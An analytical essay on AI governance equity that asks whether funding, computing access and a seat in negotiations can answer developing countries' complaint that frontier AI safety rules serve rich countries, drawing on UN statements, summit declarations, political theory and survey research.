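# Funds, computing access and a seat at the table: can they answer the charge that AI safety rules serve rich countries?

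## The objection from poorer countries and the offers made in reply

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them. The same two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Using a finished model takes far less compute, so a country that cannot build a frontier model can still use one if the company that owns it and that company's government allow it.

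Frontier-risk rules are rules, standards or agreements meant to prevent severe harm from frontier AI models, such as a crippling cyberattack, a new pathogen or a system that its operators can no longer control. They usually include testing before release, reporting to a government and limits on release. Governments are still calling for most of these measures at the international level. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for pre-deployment testing, independent evaluation, common standards and possibly an international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 22 leaders backed the appeal at its launch, by the Norwegian government's count.

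Many of the UN's 193 member states object to AI safety rules for reasons that have little to do with the rules' technical content. Their objection, referred to here as the rich-country-agenda objection, is that AI safety governance reflects the priorities and interests of a few rich, mostly Western countries. It combines four complaints, about whose risks count (agenda), who decides (voice), who bears the cost of the rules (burden) and who gains from the technology (benefit). Khalilur Rahman, Bangladesh's foreign minister, raised similar questions when he chaired a UN debate in September 2026, asking who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. Rahman also noted that five delegations had raised AI at the UN four years earlier and 128 did so in 2026, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

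### What the objectors say

Governments complain most readily about having too little say in AI rules. On 24 September 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, asked on the same day for an African stake in writing them. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, spoke more bluntly at a Security Council session that week, saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" and should not simply receive norms they had too little part in making.

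At the same session, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the proposal by some governments and researchers to slow, or "pace", frontier AI work until safety catches up. He said that Pakistan took the idea seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda can turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. Dar argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or governments cannot decide how to manage them.

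The complaint about agenda is made most fully in scholarship. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that debates that leave out African perspectives can produce measures that miss the safety and security problems the continent faces. It also argues that as powerful states concentrate on the technical side of safety, they may neglect the social and economic effects of AI, which hurts regions that are more exposed to them.

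Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made the sharpest criticism about who benefits from AI. He told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that a few conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value or income. When few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination" (Dias 2026, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*). Lamola and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made a related point about minerals. Congo supplies cobalt to the industry, and both governments want more than the price of the ore.

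A speech at the General Assembly does not bind a government. These governments also do not all want the same thing, so an offer that satisfied Barbados might not satisfy Nigeria. Dar accepted the danger but objected to who controls the restrictions. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, granted that people could use AI "to wage war" but was impatient with a risk-first approach: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed preemptive regulation by any government, so a seat on a UN body would not answer his objection.

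*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) complicates the complaint about agenda. This study of AI policy in some of the African countries most engaged with the subject finds that their governments emphasise opportunity over risk, and that their policy debates largely leave out the structural risks of advanced AI. It argues that the trade-off between innovation and safety is mostly artificial, and urges African governments to enter the global safety forums before others lock in the safeguards. If the study is right, exclusion only partly explains why African concerns are missing from the rules on severe risks, because governments that have not worked out a position on those risks have little to propose when they join the forums.

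### How many countries the initiatives left out

Exclusion itself is easier to document. A much-quoted figure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The UN advisory body, for short, took seven initiatives on AI governance from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had endorsed the relevant text of each. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count by itself. The seven were:

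- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, the seven large rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations of the first two AI summits, at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

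Seven countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 21 countries belonged to only one, and 118 belonged to none.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
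| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The number of countries that endorsed all seven initiatives could never exceed seven, because one of the initiatives was the G7 statement, which only G7 members could join. The other headline number, 118, is more reliable, because a single endorsement was enough to take a country off that list. Even so, it measures signatures rather than influence, and it stops in mid-2024. It also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which came from bodies where poorer countries have a vote.

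The UN advisory body linked gaps in the big initiatives' membership to gaps in their agendas. It listed subjects that certain regions care about but that rarely reached those agendas: the governance of training data, access to compute, help with building AI capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. On this account, these regions' lack of a voice explains why their concerns were neglected. The claim that a wider membership would have changed the agendas is a guess, though a reasonable one.

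### Capacity-building and benefit-sharing

The usual reply to the objection is to offer help alongside the rules, and these offers tend not to distinguish capacity-building from benefit-sharing. Capacity-building lets a country do something itself, such as train staff, run or test AI systems, or take part in negotiations. Benefit-sharing gives others part of the gains from AI, as money, compute, models, data or products.

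A health ministry might want software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays. If a foreign company lets the ministry's clinics use its model for free, the company is sharing a benefit. Patients may gain within weeks, but the gain ends when the company withdraws the offer. If a donor instead pays to train the ministry's own engineers to adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter) and test it on local scans, that is capacity-building. This takes much longer, and some of the engineers will leave for better pay, but those who stay can also tell the ministry whether the next vendor's product works. A grant of computing time could be either, depending on whether anyone in the country learns to use it.

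### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries supported its *Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to match. In the only sentence on developing countries, they welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", but they committed no money and assigned no institution to this.

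The UN was working on a broader answer by then. The Secretary-General had formed the advisory body in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, by the count of IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions bound no state. On 19 September 2024 they made seven recommendations:

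1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a regular policy dialogue among governments and others
3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network of centres for building capacity
5. a global fund for AI
6. a common framework for training data
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

Recommendations four to six were the offer to poorer countries in the narrow sense, and the first two responded to the complaint that these countries had too little say. None of the seven would have limited frontier models. The advisory body discussed monitoring, verification and enforcement but left them for later, in case the risks became more acute.

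Critics in the South also found the package timid because it neglected the material side of AI. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, objected that it drew attention away from where data centres stand, whose law governs them and who controls them. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) also saw no concerted effort to steer investment towards the South, and called redistribution "a distant consideration" in the UN report. Training and dialogue are easier to offer, partly because they don't require anyone to give up an asset.

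Governments took up part of the list within days. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to General Assembly resolution 79/1. Its first objective is to close digital divides, and AI governance is only the fifth. There, in the part reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, states undertook to help developing countries "to access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025). Governments did not create the fund; instead, the Secretary-General was to report on voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

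The summits moved further in the same direction. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" from the title. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities, the first of which is to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, founded a platform for public-interest AI to support work on data, compute, talent and audit. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, which mostly praises the earlier summits. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement.

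New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". Under most of them, the participants "take note" of a new charter, network or platform. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which occurs eighteen times in the Bletchley text and once in the Paris statement.

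Companies made two promises of their own there, also voluntary, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs and skills. The second was to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the global South. This could make the models noticeably better for people who do not speak English, and it also opens markets for the firms. Neither promise deals with severe harm. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors, but that the official outcome omitted them.

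Access and development gained ground partly because frontier-risk rules had lost the backing of the United States, so the change does not show that rich countries conceded the argument. The United States did not sign in Paris, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. It did sign in New Delhi, a day after the head of its delegation had said "We totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. Both remarks appear in an AFP report in The Daily Tribune, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, connect the Paris summit with the deregulatory mood of President Trump's first hundred days, and see New Delhi as a further move from governance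 towards innovation and national champions. By New Delhi, the offers of access and development were mostly being made without the safety rules they were first meant to accompany.

The new emphasis did not bring everyone in either. New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants, against about 100 at Bletchley, but only New Delhi was open to the public. Alanoca and Okolo describe civil society groups being shut out of the main discussions there while technology executives attended. Lula had gone to argue for a UN-led approach, but the declaration does not mention the UN. India's foreign ministry now lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the 90 are African. Barbados, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa are not on the list, although Nigeria and South Africa had both signed in Paris. A country may be missing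 because its government was protesting, because a ministry was slow or, in Pakistan's case, because of bad relations with India. But all five governments were among those pressing the objection at the UN seven months later.

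## Setting the tests an offer must pass

Whether a better offer would have won over Nigeria or Pakistan depends on what their governments would accept as an answer to the charge. A grant can persuade a foreign minister to stop attacking a rule without changing how other governments wrote it, so anyone judging an offer has to check whether it changes the facts the minister was complaining about.

An offer answers a complaint when it changes the situation that makes the complaint true. It softens a complaint when that situation remains but the complaining government has more to lose, or less to gain, by objecting than before. Suppose a government complains that it had no part in writing a standard for testing AI models, and a donor then builds it a data centre. If the government goes quiet because it fears losing the data centre, the donor has softened the complaint. The countries behind the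 standard would answer the complaint by letting the government help revise it. The UN debate gets quieter in either case, so silence is poor evidence that anyone has answered the complaint.

Softening the complaint can be useful, because a government that signs a treaty against engineered pathogens to get a grant has still signed it. But a rival donor can offer more, and the complaint is likely to return when the money stops.

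### A test for each complaint

| Complaint | Its ground is gone when | A sign an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda (whose risks count) | Harms that poorer countries raise get tests, staff and deadlines, as severe risks do | Before releasing a model, developers test for a harm that a poorer country put forward |
| Voice (who decides) | States that live under a rule can help to write, amend and block it | A clause changed because a poorer country objected |
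| Burden (who bears the cost) | Each country's costs match its means, and it can appeal against restrictions | Published accounts show who paid, and small firms in poorer countries pass the required tests |
| Benefit (who gains) | The gains no longer depend on a supplier's goodwill | Services, skills and income remain some years after a programme ends |

Countries differ in what they want on the agenda. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), technologically advanced countries concentrate on frontier breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, while developing countries want access, capacity and local uses. A summit declaration can easily mention inequality, so a mention doesn't settle whether the agenda reflects developing countries' priorities. It would be more telling if the subject stayed on the agenda when the host changed. Switzerland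 is to hold the summit after New Delhi, and Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that the needs of the Global Majority, a common name for the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have to stay on the core agenda there.

The tests themselves would be even better evidence. In February 2026 the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, brought ambassadors and experts together in New York. Its summary of the meeting, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), lists the lack of a shared definition of "harm", of safety thresholds and of evaluation methods as a major gap. Until governments agree on these, whoever writes the test decides what counts as harm.

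Attendance is the measure most easily mistaken for a real voice. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), the UN's new forum for discussing AI rules. That is a big change from the seven initiatives that left out 118 states. But the Dialogue writes no binding rules, and attendance figures don't show whether anyone changed anyone else's mind. In CADE's *Civil society oral input calls for inclusive participation in global AI governance*, two research and advocacy groups asked the organisers beforehand for participation that lets people influence outcomes as well as attend.

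The complaint about burden combines several problems that need to be separated before anyone can test it. At the New York meeting, participants worried that overly complex compliance would shut out small firms and startups, a burden that comes from the rules. Developing countries also complain about the energy and water that data centres use, the mining of critical minerals, and sanctions that one state imposes on another without UN approval. These burdens come from the technology or from rivalry between states, and cheaper safety testing would not reduce any of them. An offer to lighten "the burden" should specify which burdens it would reduce.

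The complaint about benefit is the hardest to test, because nobody has agreed how much would be enough. Timcke cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's remark that some sacrifices are so small that the rich could not reasonably refuse them, and others so large that the poor could not reasonably demand them. Nearly every proposal for sharing AI falls between the two. Some critics want more than any voluntary fund could provide. In a joint statement that CIPESA (2026) published before the Dialogue, two networks of campaign groups argue that AI has consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development", with a handful of American and Chinese corporations in control. If their complaint is about ownership, free access to the corporations' products will not resolve it. Because donors will otherwise declare success early and some critics will never accept that an offer is enough, donors and recipients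 would do well to agree on a level in advance.

### Why money might only soften the objection

Many critics of the offers rely on a short argument:

1. Part of the objection is about who decides.
2. Giving a country money or technology does not change who decides.
3. So money and technology leave part of the objection standing.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser developed the theory behind it, though she was not writing about AI. In *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, Fraser (2005) argued that justice requires arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Three kinds of obstacle can prevent this. People may lack the resources to take part, and the remedy is redistribution. They may be treated as lesser because cultures are ranked, and the remedy is recognition. A political body may also draw its boundaries or write its decision rules in ways that deny them a proper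 say, and the remedy is representation. Fraser held that these injustices usually occur together but that none reduces to another, so remedying one may not remedy the others.

In these terms, the complaints about burden and benefit concern distribution, the complaint about voice concerns representation, and the complaint about agenda partly concerns recognition. The Tech Global Institute, a campaign group, asked the Dialogue to stop treating policies from Africa, Asia and Latin America as secondary adaptations of European or American models. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* also lists practical requests, including regional units to audit AI systems and support for tests in many languages. It would be easy to check whether either of these had been provided.

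Fraser also distinguished two ways of denying people a say. A body may admit them but give them less of a say than others, or it may draw its boundary to exclude people its decisions affect, which she called misframing. If the G7 agreed a testing standard for models that the whole world uses, countries outside the G7 could fairly call that misframing, and a development fund for them would not end their exclusion. Fraser's slogan was "No redistribution or recognition without representation." She warned that people shut out of every political community may become "objects of charity or benevolence", unable to press claims of their own. No UN member state is in that position, though one that depends on voluntary gifts from the countries that write its rules is a little closer to it than most.

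The theory has limits here because it describes what justice requires, which may differ from what a finance minister will accept. It is also about people, and Fraser doubted that states are always the right unit for representing them, so by her standard a UN seat for an autocrat does little for the autocrat's subjects.

### Do poorer countries want a say, or the technology?

The requests developing countries make when they negotiate together seem to weaken the claim that the objection is partly about who decides. They negotiate mainly through the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China on AI. In January 2026, as preparations for the Dialogue began, the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) said that discussions of governance "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer".

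By July the group was more explicit. In its Geneva *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the meeting would succeed if more developing countries gained access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". That list does not include influence over the rules. The group then proposed work in four areas, which were permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that connects policy talk to practical help, and better coordination inside the UN. A sceptic could conclude that these governments want the technology and talk about having a say to improve their bargaining position.

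The sceptic is only half right, though.

In the same Geneva statement, the group also warned that AI governance would fail if only the technological leaders took part in it. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also calls for benefit-sharing and rejects governance by a handful of large economies alone.

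The setting also explains some of the emphasis on money. These governments were speaking in a UN forum where each already has a seat, and the G77 called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for the subject. They had little reason to ask for a vote there and good reason to keep decisions from moving elsewhere. So the group does seem to want a say, though how much varies by government. Argentina's government, for example, opposes preemptive regulation altogether, so it has little use for a vote on it.

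### Can money change who decides?

The claim that money does not change who decides is true of formal voting rules but much less true of the meetings themselves. In its April 2026 *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, the group asked the Dialogue's organisers for travel support and whether there would be interpretation. It also urged them to avoid overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small. A delegate who cannot afford the flight has no say in Geneva, whatever the resolution provides, and travel funding can fix that quite cheaply.

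Expertise costs more and takes longer to build, but a country that cannot understand a technical evaluation can do little with a vote on it. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries of the global South need a thorough understanding of the risks from highly capable AI, partly so that they don't uncritically accept the claim that such systems will be good for development. It also argues that they should be included from the start, because countries that have to fight for a voice will probably become suspicious and give the resulting rules weak support. Training would improve their understanding, but it would not reduce that suspicion if the trained officials were then excluded from making the rules.

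A very large transfer could also change who decides. The countries that write the rules have influence partly because their companies own the models. A country that could run and test good models itself would have less to fear from a supplier's refusal and more to offer in a negotiation. Few current offers are near that scale. The argument therefore works well against cash, free products and subsidised access, but less well against capacity-building, which can give a country real influence where it already has a nominal say. Capacity-building cannot help a country that has no say at all to gain one.

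*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the Oxford Martin School, treats voice and access as two needs that should be addressed together. It also takes seriously the reason leading states give for restricting access, which is that the same AI system can serve peaceful and hostile purposes. To widen access without necessarily increasing the danger, it proposes aligning interests, building participation into institutions and giving assurance about safety. Its near-term recommendations lean towards access, however. They are better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies, and only the last of these would directly give countries more voice.

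### Three imagined cases

Suppose a country has plenty of funding but no vote on AI rules. Donors have paid for a data centre and trained 500 engineers, who run the public hospitals' diagnostic software on an open-weight model. Ten richer countries then agree to bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability. The country learns of the rule from a press release. Its hospitals can keep the old model but will not get the next one. The donors had gone a long way towards meeting the complaint about benefit, and the rule partly undoes their work. The rule may be a good one, but the country had no chance to ask for an exemption for hospitals or for supervised use of the newer model.

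Another country has a full vote but no experts. Its two diplomats cover AI along with outer space and cybercrime. Three weeks before a decision, they receive a 400-page evaluation in English, and they vote with whichever ally explains it to them first. This formally answers the complaint about voice, but in effect gives the ally a second vote. The vote is still useful because richer countries now have to explain themselves to the diplomats, who can also bargain with it. Neighbouring countries could also share a team of analysts, which would cost far less than equipping each country separately. The stronger regional bodies that Adan and colleagues recommend could provide such a team.

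In the last case a fund helps countries whether or not they accept frontier-risk rules. Nobody can accuse it of buying signatures, and a recipient that does sign gives other countries some evidence of its actual views. But a recipient that rejects a limit on releasing models may still feel its effects, because the companies that build those models operate in countries that accepted it, and refusing the limit gives the recipient no power to amend it. The donors, meanwhile, have paid without getting any assurance about safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers the opposite design for an international body that would develop and share advanced AI, and suggests that countries might have to take part in a governance regime to become members. Such a condition would reassure donors but make it harder to dispel the suspicion that they are buying signatures. The same paper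 cautions that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access, so even an unconditional fund could leave the complaint about benefit unanswered if it paid only for access.

### Fair procedure or good results: the survey evidence

Some political scientists who study why people accept international bodies have compared the effect of a fair say in decisions with that of a fair share of the benefits. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to groups that read one short, favourable, hypothetical description of an international body. Everyone then rated their confidence in that body from 0 to 10. Each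 person did this for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| What the description was about | Rise in confidence over the control group (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Openness of decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
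| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so both procedure and results affected confidence. Equal benefits raised confidence somewhat more than an equal say did, but the researchers compared each description only with no description, and the 0.127 gap between the two could be chance. When they looked at the three bodies separately, with fewer answers for each, an equal say had no significant effect on confidence in any of them, and equal benefits had a significant effect only for the IMF. For climate, none of the six descriptions made a significant difference.

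One explanation from Dellmuth and colleagues is that people set higher standards for bodies with more power over them. The IMF has a lot of power over the countries that borrow from it, and the UN climate body has very little. If that is right, an equal say will matter more once an AI body can bind states than while it only hosts discussions. But they also suggest others, including that people already had firm views on climate after the Paris Agreement, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

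Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, extended the analysis to seven organisations, adding the African Union and three other regional bodies, and again found that both procedure and results mattered. They also give examples of politicians using each kind of argument. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines attacked the UN for failing to prevent wars and massacres. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, dismissed the G20 in 2010 as "a self-appointed group", so complaints about procedure evidently don't come only from poor countries.

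Ordinary citizens do not negotiate AI rules, so a survey of people nearer to power is more useful here. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) surveyed 860 leading figures in six countries and in international organisations between 2017 and 2019. About half were politicians and officials. Respondents had more confidence in the IMF, the UN climate body or the Security Council if they thought their country benefited more from it, but not if they thought their country had more influence there. This seems to weaken the case for trying to win over governments by offering them seats.

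In the same survey, leaders who were more satisfied with a body's fairness also tended to have more confidence in it, and this held for all three bodies. For the IMF, predicted confidence rose from 0.80 among those wholly dissatisfied with its fairness to 2.45 among those wholly satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 3. Leaders may therefore care more about whether a body treats countries fairly than about gaining one more seat for their own country. However, the fairness question did not separate fair procedures from fair results, and people who already trust the IMF may call it fair for that reason. Verhaegen and colleagues also chose their respondents by quota, so the results may not hold for leaders elsewhere.

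Staff of international organisations expect states to comply somewhat more when all members take part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominate. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) described an invented organisation to 978 officials from 35 real ones and varied four of its features at random. Letting all members take part raised expected compliance by 0.145 on a scale from −2 to 2, and using economic sanctions instead of naming and shaming raised it by 0.170. Stronger monitoring and the use of outside experts made no significant difference. The effects are modest, and governments might dispute the officials' predictions about them. Only 8.4% of the people invited to the survey responded.

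None of these surveys covered AI or governments' formal positions. The national samples came from rich and middle-income countries, so they leave out the least developed countries, which have the most to gain from a fund. Respondents also never had to choose between money without a vote and a vote without money, the choice most offers present. Still, the findings make it unlikely that procedure alone or results alone would satisfy everyone. Research on whether aid changes UN votes comes closer to what governments do, although a vote that follows a grant may show only that the grant softened an objection.

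## Choosing what to share and which countries need it most

Whether a grant does more than soften an objection depends a good deal on what it buys. The right purchase depends on what the country already has, since a ministry with a few hours of electricity a day has little use for a large open-weight model.

### What donors can share

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published a widely used list of options in 2025. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, summarise it as three approaches: sharing resources for developing AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. The full GovAI report also lists the reasons people give for sharing, including inclusive economic growth and technological self-determination. Those reasons can favour different offers. For example, free access to a foreign model might raise a country's growth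 quickly but leave it more dependent.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, an early plan for sharing profits. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, cite it as a way of spreading benefits deliberately instead of leaving it to markets. The promise is easier to sign because it costs a company almost nothing at first. But it also provides no money until the windfall arrives, so it can't help a country hire the AI engineers it lacks today.

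GovAI's categories are too broad for planning a programme. The table lists six things a donor could share. It leaves out compute, which most of the six need to run.

| What donors share | What it lets a country do | What it takes to keep up | Complaint it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pay for whatever it lacks most, including salaries | Renewal by the donor | Benefit |
| Skills | Adapt systems, judge vendors, brief diplomats | Retraining, and pay that stops people leaving | Benefit, voice |
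| Data | Adapt and test any model for local use | Collection, correction, privacy protection | Benefit, agenda |
| Models | Run and alter AI without asking a supplier | Engineers, compute, newer versions | Benefit |
| Finished applications | Improve a service within weeks | Licence fees or the supplier's goodwill | Benefit |
| Ability to test AI | Check systems before use, argue over standards | Staff, fresh tests, access to new models | Agenda, voice |

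Cash is the most flexible of these and the easiest for a donor to stop. The poorest countries cannot easily replace it by borrowing. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General notes that returns on AI investment in these countries are often too low, given the risk, to attract enough private money.

The same UN report divides people with AI skills into those who build new models, those who adapt existing ones to a problem, and those who use AI tools at work. The last group is surely the cheapest to train, so a donor who wants a large headcount will train mostly users. A Saudi centre affiliated with UNESCO, for example, offers women a 26-hour online course that ends in a Microsoft certificate. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 29,000 women registered in a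 year, that 6,000 from 86 countries finished, and that the completion rate was 89%. Since 6,000 is about a fifth of 29,000, the 89% must leave out most of those who registered, perhaps because they had not started. Kenya has used the programme to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The training could help its diplomats follow an AI negotiation but probably would not enable them to adapt a model.

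Foreign companies want to hire people who can adapt AI models. The UN suggests giving graduates incentives to stay and emigrants ways to help from abroad. It also warns that AI skills need constant updating, so the benefits of a single round of donor-funded training will fade.

A downloaded open-weight model is safer than a subscription in one respect, because nobody can withdraw the copy. But it becomes outdated, and the country needs its own engineers to run it. A finished application demands less of the recipient, and it may also suit the donor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays a suggestion from the GovAI report that sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A health ministry can still accept free software, but it should ask what changing supplier would cost in three years.

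The ability to test AI affects who makes decisions about it as well as who benefits from it. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. It also found that AI companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products, according to The Next Web (2026). The same month, the South Centre asked for institutions in developing countries that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", and for a substantive role in setting safety approaches. The first request supports the second, because a country with its own testers can bring evidence to debates about standards. It can also refuse a bad product, though it still can't force the developer to fix the problems its testers find.

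### The UN's five tiers

To decide who needs what, the UN sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity".

| Tier | What a country typically has | What would take it to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Weak power and internet, few experts, little usable data, usually no strategy | The minimum irreducible AI capacity, a phased strategy, a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government, early pilots | More compute, a choice of priority sectors, applied research |
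| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized data centres, better university courses, some start-ups | Larger data and computing systems, legal safeguards, money for start-ups |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, stable energy, a skilled workforce | The means to train large models, advanced hardware, frontier research |
| 4: AI developers | Its own foundation models and large domestic compute | (top tier) |

The UN uses the term "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for the least a country needs to begin. It consists of some skills, compute, data and models, plus a national strategy and international links. The UN presumably calls it irreducible because the parts are of little use separately. Running a model, for example, takes both engineers and compute.

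The tier descriptions name no countries, but the UN expects the bottom two tiers to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Malawi is landlocked and one of the least developed countries, so suppose it starts at tier 0. Most Malawians live by farming, and more of them speak Chichewa than any other language. The government might therefore make crop advice in Chichewa its first project. It would write the project into a strategy with dates and a responsible ministry, then set up a national AI centre to manage shared equipment, run training and follow international talks on standards.

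The centre would need its own small computing facility and rented cloud computing for anything larger. The UN thinks this mix, funded by taxes, aid or philanthropy, is probably the most workable start for a country that offers investors little return. The centre's engineers would download an open-weight model instead of training one. They would adapt it with real questions from farmers and answers that agricultural advisers had checked, then try it in a few districts. If the pilot ran, and the centre had a small group of specialists and officials who could negotiate effectively in international talks, Malawi would fit the tier 1 description. The UN thinks that, with enough funding, a group of countries could take this step in two to four years.

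That may be optimistic. The UN's list of steps to tier 1 omits electricity and internet connections, although the UN treats both as essential elsewhere in the same report. Without a signal, for example, a farmer can't receive crop advice. The UN also expects the minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first, which is odd because Malawi has more than a thousand times as many people as Tuvalu. A very small state would probably do better sharing a centre with its neighbours.

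### Finding the countries in greatest need

A national AI strategy is the easiest part of the minimum to count. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had none. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have one. The 2024 and 2026 figures cover different groups of countries, so they don't show whether strategies have become more common.

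The lack of an AI strategy is a rather weak sign that a country needs help. The UN admits that many countries with strategies have no clear plan to carry them out, and a consultant can write a strategy for a government that has nobody to implement it. A donor would learn more by asking how many people in the country could adapt an AI model today, and who employs them.

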